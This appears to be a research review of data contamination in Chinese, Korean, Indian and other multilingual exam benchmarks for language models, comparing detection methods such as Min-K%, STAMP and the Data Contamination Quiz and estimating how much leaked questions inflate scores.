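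*C2LEVA* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2025) combines several protections against contamination in a test with 8,989 English and 7,126 Chinese items. The items don't come from exams. Programs generate some by rule and build others from recent web text, so the test can be renewed automatically. *C2LEVA* warns that new text may still repeat old material, which is also true of new exams because examiners reuse questions. It filters most of the text-based items with Min-K%, using Llama-3 8B as a stand-in for other models. But Min-K% is unreliable for single questions, so this filter would miss many repeats and throw out some unseen items.

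Li and colleagues also encrypt the released files to prevent accidental training on them. They add random character sequences to some items as a watermark against deliberate cheating, which lets them test later whether a model has trained on the files. They use a detection threshold of about p = 0.05, which would wrongly flag about one clean model in twenty. Neither measure would affect copies of exam questions on preparation websites.

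### How large is the fall, and are these tests still usable?

Models from 2023 probably scored a few points lower on a whole exam that was new to them. GPT-4 lost between 0.6 and 2.4 points on the 2023 gaokao, though much of that may be because the exam was harder. The ChatGLM models lost about 6 points, of which perhaps 3 to 6 could be score inflation. This is similar to the roughly 4 points that remained for Yi 6B on C-Eval after adjusting for subject and level, although that estimate comes from a quite different method. The fall in maths on AGIEval was much larger, at 20 points, but GPT-4's results the following year make it a poor estimate of inflation.

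For the strongest models of late 2025, the CSAT only sets an upper limit on how much contamination inflates scores. Large inflation is implausible in school maths, because these models already score close to full marks on new questions. It is more plausible for weaker models and for exams that depend on obscure facts, such as licensing exams. Comparing scores on old and new licensing papers would now be more useful than another maths test.

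Yearly exams can still be used for this, and new ones appear regularly. KMMLU-Pro takes its questions from each year's Korean licensing exams, and India holds new JEE and NEET entrance exams for engineering and medicine every year. A single subject gives too few questions, but Lei and colleagues count 490 new questions in one year's gaokao, close to the 500 needed to detect a 5-point fall. Each exam is new to only one generation of models, though, so the November 2025 CSAT can't be assumed unseen by a model trained in the summer of 2026.

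Exams vary in difficulty from year to year, so raw scores from different years aren't comparable. LLMEval-Fair handles a similar problem by dividing each model's score by the score of a reference model, Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro. Testers of yearly exams could do the same with an open model whose files never change. If its training ended before the earliest exam in the comparison, its score would change only with the exams' difficulty.

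Private banks are more convenient for testing many models, but outsiders can't check the questions or confirm that they are still unseen. The banks can also become too easy. Doubao scored 93.7 out of 100 on LLMEval-Fair, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.2. At that level, a few errors in the answer key matter about as much as the differences between the best models.

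## Does contamination differ between Chinese, Korean, Indian and other languages?

Contamination very probably differs between languages, because countries publish their exams differently and some languages have far more text online than others. The size of the difference is much harder to establish. Researchers found nearly half of C-Eval's public questions online and under 2% of KMMLU's, but they used different search methods. A 2026 audit applied the same tests in many languages and found almost no sign of contamination in exam questions, but there are good reasons to distrust that result.

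### Why might some languages leak more?

A leaked question does more harm if its answer leaks too, and exam bodies differ in whether they publish answers. The official website of UGC-NET, an Indian exam for university teaching posts, has both the papers and the answer keys. Spain's UNED typically doesn't publish the answers, so copies with answers come from preparation academies.

File formats also affect contamination, though probably less than benchmark builders hope. HWP files are probably safer than PDFs or web pages because few tools outside Korea read them, but the format protects a question only until someone reposts it. Lee and colleagues took many of the questions in their Korean benchmark from PDFs, but did not measure whether this reduced contamination. They also crawled the web for technical licensing questions, which probably make up much of engineering, the benchmark's largest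 subject. They then removed every question that any of four models answered correctly. This would have removed most of the questions whose answers those models had memorised, so the finished benchmark can't show how much Korean exam material had leaked.

A large exam-preparation industry should produce more copies of exam questions with the answers attached, and more sites that reword the questions. China's industry is large enough that one seller lists 12 million school problems with solutions.

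The amount of web text varies enormously between languages. *IndicParam*, the benchmark built from UGC-NET papers, gives word counts for its languages in FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus. Marathi has 1.5 billion words, while Bodo, a language of north-east India with about 1.5 million speakers, has 0.8 million. A given exam question is therefore less likely to be online in Bodo, but a single leaked file would make up a much larger share of a model's Bodo training data. The benchmark's questions average about 16 words, so its 1,313 Bodo questions total about 21,000 words, equal to 2.6% of the Bodo text in FineWeb2. The Marathi questions would equal about 0.001% of the Marathi text.

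A benchmark's age affects how far its own files have spread, but the exam questions in it are older. *IndicParam* came out in late 2025 with questions from 2012 to 2018, so the exam papers had already had at least seven years to circulate.

### Indian exams and their copies

India has many competitive exams, and researchers have turned several of them into benchmarks.

| Exam | Purpose | Benchmark | Questions |
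|---|---|---|---|
| JEE Advanced | Entry to the Indian Institutes of Technology | JEEBench | 515, in English |
| AIIMS PG and NEET PG | Postgraduate medical training | MedMCQA | Over 194,000, in English, including mock tests |
| UGC-NET | PhD places and university teaching posts | IndicParam | 13,207, in 11 languages and a Sanskrit-English mix |
| UGC-NET and UPSC, the civil service exam | As above, and senior government posts | ParamBench | 17,275, in Hindi |
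| National and state exams | Qualifications, study and government jobs | MILU | 79,617, in 10 Indian languages and English |

Indian exam questions are easy to find with answers. JEE Advanced has an official online archive, and coaching companies publish full solutions. *MedMCQA* (2022) reports taking its questions, which come with explanations, from official papers going back to 1991 and from open websites and books that had compiled mock tests and online test series.

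India's national exam papers usually come in English and Hindi, and some in many more languages, so the same question can be online in several official versions with one answer key. A model tested in Hindi may have trained on the English version, though this translated exposure usually helps less than seeing the question in the language of the test. State exams are mostly in the state's own language and ask about local matters, such as a Maharashtra government decision in November 2001, so a model would have fewer chances to see their questions in English.

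A quarter of MILU is machine translation from its own English questions, which Verma and colleagues had GPT-4o translate to fill gaps in some subjects. The share varies greatly between languages:

| Language | Questions | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 4,099 | 83% |
| Malayalam | 4,321 | 78% |
| Odia | 4,525 | 69% |
| Gujarati | 4,827 | 57% |
| Bengali | 6,638 | 24% |
| Hindi | 14,837 | 1% |

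Most of MILU's Punjabi questions therefore did not exist in that wording before the benchmark's release. A search of Punjabi web text would find few of them, even if every English original were online with its answer. A lower contamination rate for Punjabi than for Hindi could simply reflect how Verma and colleagues used translation to fill gaps. They report no contamination check in their main text.

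*IndicParam* states that its questions were not known to have appeared in earlier studies of language models. But this only rules out copies in other benchmarks, and the exam papers and answer keys were already on the exam's official website.

### Did GPT-4 do worse on a new JEE paper?

In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) built JEEBench from eight years of JEE Advanced papers, leaving out questions with diagrams. They checked the benchmark for contamination and concluded that the level was low.

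They began by searching C4, an older English web corpus, for 50 physics and chemistry questions, and found no long matches. They left out maths because its formulas make exact matches harder to find, a problem that also affects physics and chemistry, though less severely.

Next they searched Common Crawl's index for several popular sites that publish full JEE solutions. They found pages with solutions to 30 of the 515 questions, just under 6%. This is a lower limit, because they searched only for those sites. Li and colleagues' Bing searches could find C-Eval questions on any site, so the 6% doesn't show that JEE questions leak less than Chinese ones. The index was also from mid-2023, well after GPT-4's training data ended.

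GPT-4 scored 39.2% on the 30 questions and 35.0% on the whole benchmark. The mix of subjects explains the difference, because 19 of the 30 were chemistry, where GPT-4 averaged 46.8%, and 11 were maths, where it averaged 28.0%. At those rates, it would have scored 39.9% without any help from memory. Removing the 30 questions lowered its overall score only to 34.7%. When asked to continue the 50 sampled questions from their opening words, GPT-4 also did not reproduce any numbers or options that it could not have guessed.

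The most useful check was the 2023 exam, held in June, after OpenAI had released GPT-4. When the researchers combined eight attempts at each question, GPT-4 scored 33.8% on that exam and 39.6% on the older papers. If the papers were equally hard, memorising about 9% of the older answers would explain the gap. But the 2023 paper had only 65 usable questions, so the gap has a standard error of about 6 points, as large as the gap. Arora and colleagues also point out that some older papers, such as 2017's, were easier. They counted the 2022 paper among the older ones, although it was probably new to GPT-4 as well. The result is consistent with little or no contamination and makes heavy contamination unlikely.

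They suggest adding 40 to 50 new questions a year. This would keep the benchmark fresh, but collecting the 500 new questions needed to detect a 5-point fall would take about ten years.

### MedMCQA and medical models

The best evidence that exposure may have raised a score on an Indian exam comes from Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model's accuracy on questions that do and don't overlap with its training data, across nine test sets. Accuracy was slightly higher on the overlapping questions in six of them, but the difference was statistically significant only on MedMCQA, the Indian exam set, where it was 4.6 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 7.7).

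This result is still narrowly significant after a standard correction for the chance that one of nine comparisons looks significant by luck (the p-value rises from roughly 0.005 to 0.04). The 4.6-point effect applies only to the overlapping questions, which made up no more than 48% of any test set, so on this evidence it can inflate the model's 72.3% on MedMCQA by at most about 2 points. As with C-Eval, the questions that circulate most may also be easier. Unlike most of the Chinese and Korean comparisons, this one doesn't depend on a stand-in corpus, because Google could search its own training data.

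MedMCQA, like C-Eval, keeps the answers to its test questions private, so researchers often use the validation set, whose answers are public. *MedLLM* (2026), for example, reports scores on those 4,183 validation questions. If most published scores come from the validation set, keeping the test answers private does little to protect those scores from contamination.

### Low scores limit how much models can have memorised

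For the smaller Indian languages, the models' scores put a limit on contamination without any detector. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses among four options, except for a share $c$ of answers that it has memorised. If it scores $s$, then

$$c = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

This is the most the model can have memorised, because any real knowledge would account for part of the score. The limit assumes that the model does at least as well as guessing on questions it hasn't memorised.

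On *IndicParam*, GPT-5 scored 31.6% in Bodo, so it can have memorised at most 9% of the Bodo answers. The limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 48.1%, is 31%. Gemini scored 80.3% on the mixed Sanskrit-English questions, which gives a limit of 74%, too high to be useful. Low scores also can't rule out question-only contamination, since a model may have memorised a question's wording and still answer it incorrectly.

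So for now, large score inflation is implausible in the languages with the least web text. That could change quickly as models improve.

### Two tests in many languages

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, an October 2026 audit by Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, covers 51 multilingual benchmarks made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. It tests seven open models for contamination on some of these datasets, including MILU, IndicParam and INCLUDE. The models are Tiny Aya, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, Qwen3 4B and two versions of Aya Expanse.

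The first test is STAMP, by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*. They designed it for people who are about to publish a benchmark. A language model rewrites every question several times, and each rewrite carries a watermark, a slight preference for certain words that depends on a secret key. The creators publish one version and keep the others. Later they compute, for each question $i$,

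$$d_i = \mathrm{PPL}(\text{published version}) - \text{average PPL of the private versions},$$

and test whether the average $d_i$ is below zero. All the versions come from the same process and differ only in a randomly chosen key, so a model has no reason to prefer the published one unless it trained on it.

In the STAMP paper's own experiments, four benchmarks were each inserted once into 6.7 billion tokens of training text for a model with 1 billion parameters. STAMP detected all four, with p-values below 0.001. A rival method that compares original questions with rewrites detected only one.

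The second test is the *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023), in which a model must pick out the exact wording of a benchmark item from among decoys. Another model writes the decoys by replacing some of the item's words with synonyms. For example, one of MILU's English questions is "In a Sitar, which type of sound vibrations are produced?", and a decoy might ask what kind of sound vibrations a sitar generates. The prompt names the benchmark and includes "none of these" as a fifth option.

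Models tend to favour certain positions, such as option A. The quiz therefore starts with a round of four decoys and no original, to find the positions the model picks less than a fifth of the time. In the next round, the original goes into those positions. If the model picks them much more often than before, it has probably seen the original. Golchin and Surdeanu designed the quiz to detect only word-for-word exposure.

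Uppadhyay and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 397B to write nine paraphrases of each item for STAMP, and GPT-4.1 to write the decoys for the quiz. STAMP tests one model in one language at a time, and they counted a model-language pair as contaminated if its p-value was below 0.05. The fourth column below is 5% of the number of pairs, which is how many false alarms to expect if nothing had leaked and the test worked as intended.

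| Benchmark | Content | Pairs flagged by STAMP | Expected false alarms | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | Indian exams | 0 of 77 (0.0%) | 4 | 21.7 |
| INCLUDE | Exams in 44 languages | 3 of 308 (1.0%) | 15 | 18.8 |
| IndicParam | Indian exams | 3 of 69 (4.3%) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Global MMLU | MMLU in English and 41 other languages | 5 of 292 (1.7%) | 15 | 17.5 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in 14 other languages | 2 of 98 (2.0%) | 5 | 19.6 |
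| FLORES | Translation | 15 of 1,252 (1.2%) | 63 | not tested |
| AfriMGSM | School maths, mainly African languages | 26 of 124 (21.0%) | 6 | 18.4 |
| MGSM | School maths | 35 of 77 (45.5%) | 4 | 30.9 |
| PAWS-X | Pairs of similar sentences | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 1 | 32.6 |

Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that older, better-known benchmarks are the most contaminated and that newer ones, such as MILU and INCLUDE, are much less so. They put the score from guessing on the quiz at 20%, and the scores for all three exam sets are close to or below that.

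### Too few false alarms

Across the exam benchmarks MILU, INCLUDE and IndicParam, STAMP flagged 6 of 454 pairs, which is suspiciously few because chance alone should have produced about 23. On FLORES, it flagged 15 when chance should have produced 63. Results for the same model in different languages are not independent, which makes the number of flags less predictable but doesn't change the expected number.

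Most likely, the models found the paraphrases easier to predict than the originals, whether or not they had seen the originals. The same problem probably affected KMMLU's paraphrase check. STAMP was meant to avoid it, but can do so only if a rewritten version of the benchmark is published, and MILU and INCLUDE were published with their original questions. According to its own description, the audit compares those originals with new paraphrases. Rastogi and colleagues warn against this comparison because language models assign higher probability to text written by language models. In their data, even a simple classifier that counts words could tell originals from rewrites on four of five benchmarks. They also state that their method does not work for content that is already public.

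Global MMLU's English part is MMLU, so it offers another check on STAMP. DCLM contains exact copies of more than a quarter of a sample of MMLU's questions, usually with the answers, and it would be surprising if none of the seven models had trained on any of them. Yet for six of the models, STAMP flagged none of Global MMLU's 42 languages, including English. If STAMP misses contamination in English MMLU, its 0.0% for MILU is very weak evidence that Indian exam questions haven't leaked.

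A bias towards paraphrases should have hidden contamination in MGSM and PAWS-X too, yet their rates are high, so the models may well have trained on those benchmarks. Alternatively, the bias may favour the original wording for some kinds of text. A terse exam question becomes smoother when a language model rewrites it, whereas a simple story about apples may become more laboured. Running the same comparison on models older than each benchmark would help to separate these explanations.

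Two contamination tests gave very different results on FLORES. In Ahuja and colleagues' earlier study, the question-order test flagged all seven models tested, while STAMP flagged 1.2% of pairs. The question-order test may have raised false alarms because of how FLORES groups its sentences, and STAMP may have missed real leaks. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough.

### What does a quiz score of 20% mean?

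The quiz results look clean for a different reason. The quiz deliberately puts the original in positions the model rarely picks, which lowers the chance score below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. If a model picks option C only 8% of the time and recognises nothing, it should score about 8% when the original is at C. This explains how Qwen3 4B could average 3.8% on IndicParam, which would be almost impossible if its chance level were 20%.

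Golchin and Surdeanu correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where the guessing rate is how often the model picked the same position in the first round. MILU's average score of 21.7% would give a kappa of about 13% if that rate were 10%, but only 2% if it were 20%. The audit also computed a conservative rate, but its published comparison uses the uncorrected maximum across positions, which inflates the score a little, by perhaps 3 points with 100 questions. So MILU's average, though close to 20%, could reflect some recognition or none.

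The models averaged 37.9% on MILU's English questions, compared with 18.6% on its questions in other languages and 26.1% on MMLU in English. This may be because Indian exam questions in English are very widely copied, or because their phrasing stands out from GPT-4.1's. STAMP flagged none of the models on MILU's English questions.

Small differences between quiz scores mean little. The English parts of MGSM and AfriMGSM use the same 100 problems, and only the benchmark's name in the prompt differs. Changing the name shifted the score by 9.7 points on average, and by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma also had the highest scores on all three exam sets, from 36.0% to 40.6%, so the model with the clearest apparent sign of contamination is also the most sensitive to the benchmark's name.

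### Weak decoys can look like clean data

Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that both tests depend on how well another model writes in each language. If GPT-4.1 has few synonyms to draw on in a language, its decoys will hardly differ from the original question. For example, "Which of the following is the capital of India?" has only a few words that a decoy can change in English, and a limited vocabulary leaves even fewer. A model that has been trained on the question many times may then be unable to tell the original from the decoys and score near chance.

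The decoys differed most from the originals in the English version of Global MMLU, at 48.1%, and least in the Amharic version of AfriMGSM, at 5.8%. The difference was below 10% in 8 of the 85 combinations of benchmark and language, which the paper regards as close to unsolvable. Poor decoys can also cause the opposite error. If GPT-4.1 misspells a word or changes the meaning, the model being tested can pick the original because it is the only sensible option.

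STAMP has similar problems. Uneven paraphrases add noise, so the test is less likely to detect a real leak. The watermark works by favouring certain tokens, and a tokenizer that splits a language's text into many small fragments can weaken it.

The weak-decoy error is the more misleading of the two because it produces the result people expect. Low-resource languages have less text online, so people may accept a finding of lower contamination without questioning the test. On AfriMGSM, the models averaged 45.7% in English and 15.3% in the other languages. Part of that gap may be real, but the Amharic decoys alone show that some of it could come from the test.

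As a useful control, researchers could train a model on known questions in each language and see how many the quiz detects. If it detected 80% in English and 20% in Amharic after the same training, they could correct for the difference or stop comparing the two languages.

### Why do the Chinese results look so different?

The 45.8% for C-Eval is the share of its questions that are somewhere online, while the 0.0% for MILU is the share of models and languages in which the whole benchmark's original wording stands out on average. These are different measures, so both figures could be true of the same benchmark.

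The choice of models also matters, since the clear C-Eval gaps came from two Chinese companies' models, not from Llama-2 or Mistral. The audit's models are closer to Llama-2 in this respect, because none comes from an Indian developer. Four of the audit's seven models also appear in IndicParam's own results, where they averaged between 28% and 36%. By the limit above, they can't have memorised more than about 14% of its answers. This is better evidence of low score inflation on IndicParam than the STAMP result.

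Six of the seven models came out before IndicParam, so they could not have trained on its files. Llama 3.1 8B came out before MILU, and three others came out about a month after it. For these four, the tests could probably detect only earlier copies of the exam questions, and only if their wording was close enough to the benchmark's.

That suggests another explanation, which is that exam questions already circulate in so many wordings that no single one stands out. Suppose each copy in the training data makes its exact wording one unit easier to predict, and any other wording of the question 0.8 units easier. If a model trains on ten identical copies, the original gains 10 units and a new paraphrase gains 8. If it trains on ten differently worded copies, one of them matching the benchmark, the original gains 8.2 and a new paraphrase still gains 8. The model has learned the question about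 equally well in both cases, but the difference the tests measure shrinks from 2 units to 0.2.

It is plausible that exposure to one wording of a question contaminates other wordings, but the real numbers are unknown. Shi and colleagues could detect paraphrases of seen articles almost as well as the articles themselves. Exam questions also recur in new forms, as KMMLU's duplicates show, and Indian exam papers add official translations. But many copies keep the original form. Qwen2 72B ranked the published option order first for 42% of the questions in CMB, the Chinese medical benchmark, which would be hard to explain if every website had its own version.

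Many wordings probably hide some leaks, but they can't be the main reason for the audit's low exam rates, because they would lower the STAMP flag rate to the 5% expected by chance, not to 1%. The bias towards paraphrases explains the rest more simply. The INCLUDE results also fit this explanation, since STAMP flagged none of the benchmark's languages for Qwen3 4B, even though its Chinese questions include some from CMMLU. The low rates therefore seem to depend on the test rather than the country.

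Two fairly easy tests could check whether the apparent difference between Chinese and Hindi is real. One is to run Li and colleagues' Bing search on a few hundred of MILU's untranslated Hindi questions. The other is to run the audit's version of STAMP on C-Eval with the original Yi and Qwen models. If the search found 40% of the Hindi questions and STAMP missed the Chinese leak, most of the apparent difference would disappear.

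### What developers report

Developers could settle much of this by searching their own training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the reports for 23 recent model releases and found no contamination analysis in 20 of them. For the other three, Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, developers used techniques designed for English benchmarks. The reports for the eight closed models included no contamination results.

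Eight of the 23 releases reported no multilingual test scores, and hardly any used MILU. Developers who don't report a MILU score have little reason to train on the benchmark deliberately, but they also have little reason to remove its questions from their training data. K2-Horizon's developers, for example, removed matches only for the benchmarks in their report.

Many languages appear in only one dataset, so if that dataset leaked, there would be no other score to check the contaminated one against. The audit reports the share of such languages as 36%, but its own count, 48 of 219, is 22%.

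### How far can the languages be compared?

Outside China, Korea and India, the clearest evidence of contamination is for Portuguese, where a search of three corpora found considerable contamination of Brazil's ENEM and BLUEX exams. INCLUDE has Japanese, Arabic, Vietnamese and Persian questions, but the audit raised only three flags in total, so at most three of INCLUDE's 44 languages were flagged for any model. Given how the test behaved elsewhere, so few flags are hardly evidence that exams in those languages are clean.

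As the table shows, the measurements best support comparisons within one language, such as KMMLU against KMMLU-Pro. None of them is good enough to rank Chinese, Korean and Indian exams by how much they have leaked.

| Language | What researchers measured | Result | Use for comparing languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Bing search for C-Eval's public questions, then models' scores on those found and not found | 45.8% found; two Chinese models scored clearly higher on them | Good evidence of leaks, but no other non-English exam set had the same search |
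| Taiwanese Mandarin | Min-K% on two benchmarks | The set from a website looked more familiar | Weak, because the wording also differed |
| Korean | N-gram search of FineWeb2 | 1.88% of KMMLU found, none of KMMLU-Pro | Fair within Korean; probably misses reworded copies |
| English, Indian exams | Partial index search and one new paper for JEEBench; overlap with one model's training data for MedMCQA | 6% found and a fall within chance; 4.6 points higher with overlap | Weak for JEEBench, fair for MedMCQA |
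| Hindi and other Indian languages | STAMP and the quiz on MILU and IndicParam | 0.0% and 4.3% of pairs flagged; quiz averages of 21.7% and 14.7% | Very weak; low scores are better evidence of little inflation on IndicParam |
| Portuguese | Search of three corpora for 50-character strings | Considerable contamination of ENEM and BLUEX | Fair evidence of leaks, but not of their effect on scores |
| Spanish | Scores on private exam questions and on MMLU | No lower overall on the private questions | Weak, because difficulty may differ |
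| Basque | Overlap with one model's training data | Shared names of laws and offices, but no leaked answers | Covers one model only |
| Japanese, Arabic, Vietnamese, Persian | STAMP on INCLUDE | At most three of 44 languages flagged | Almost none |
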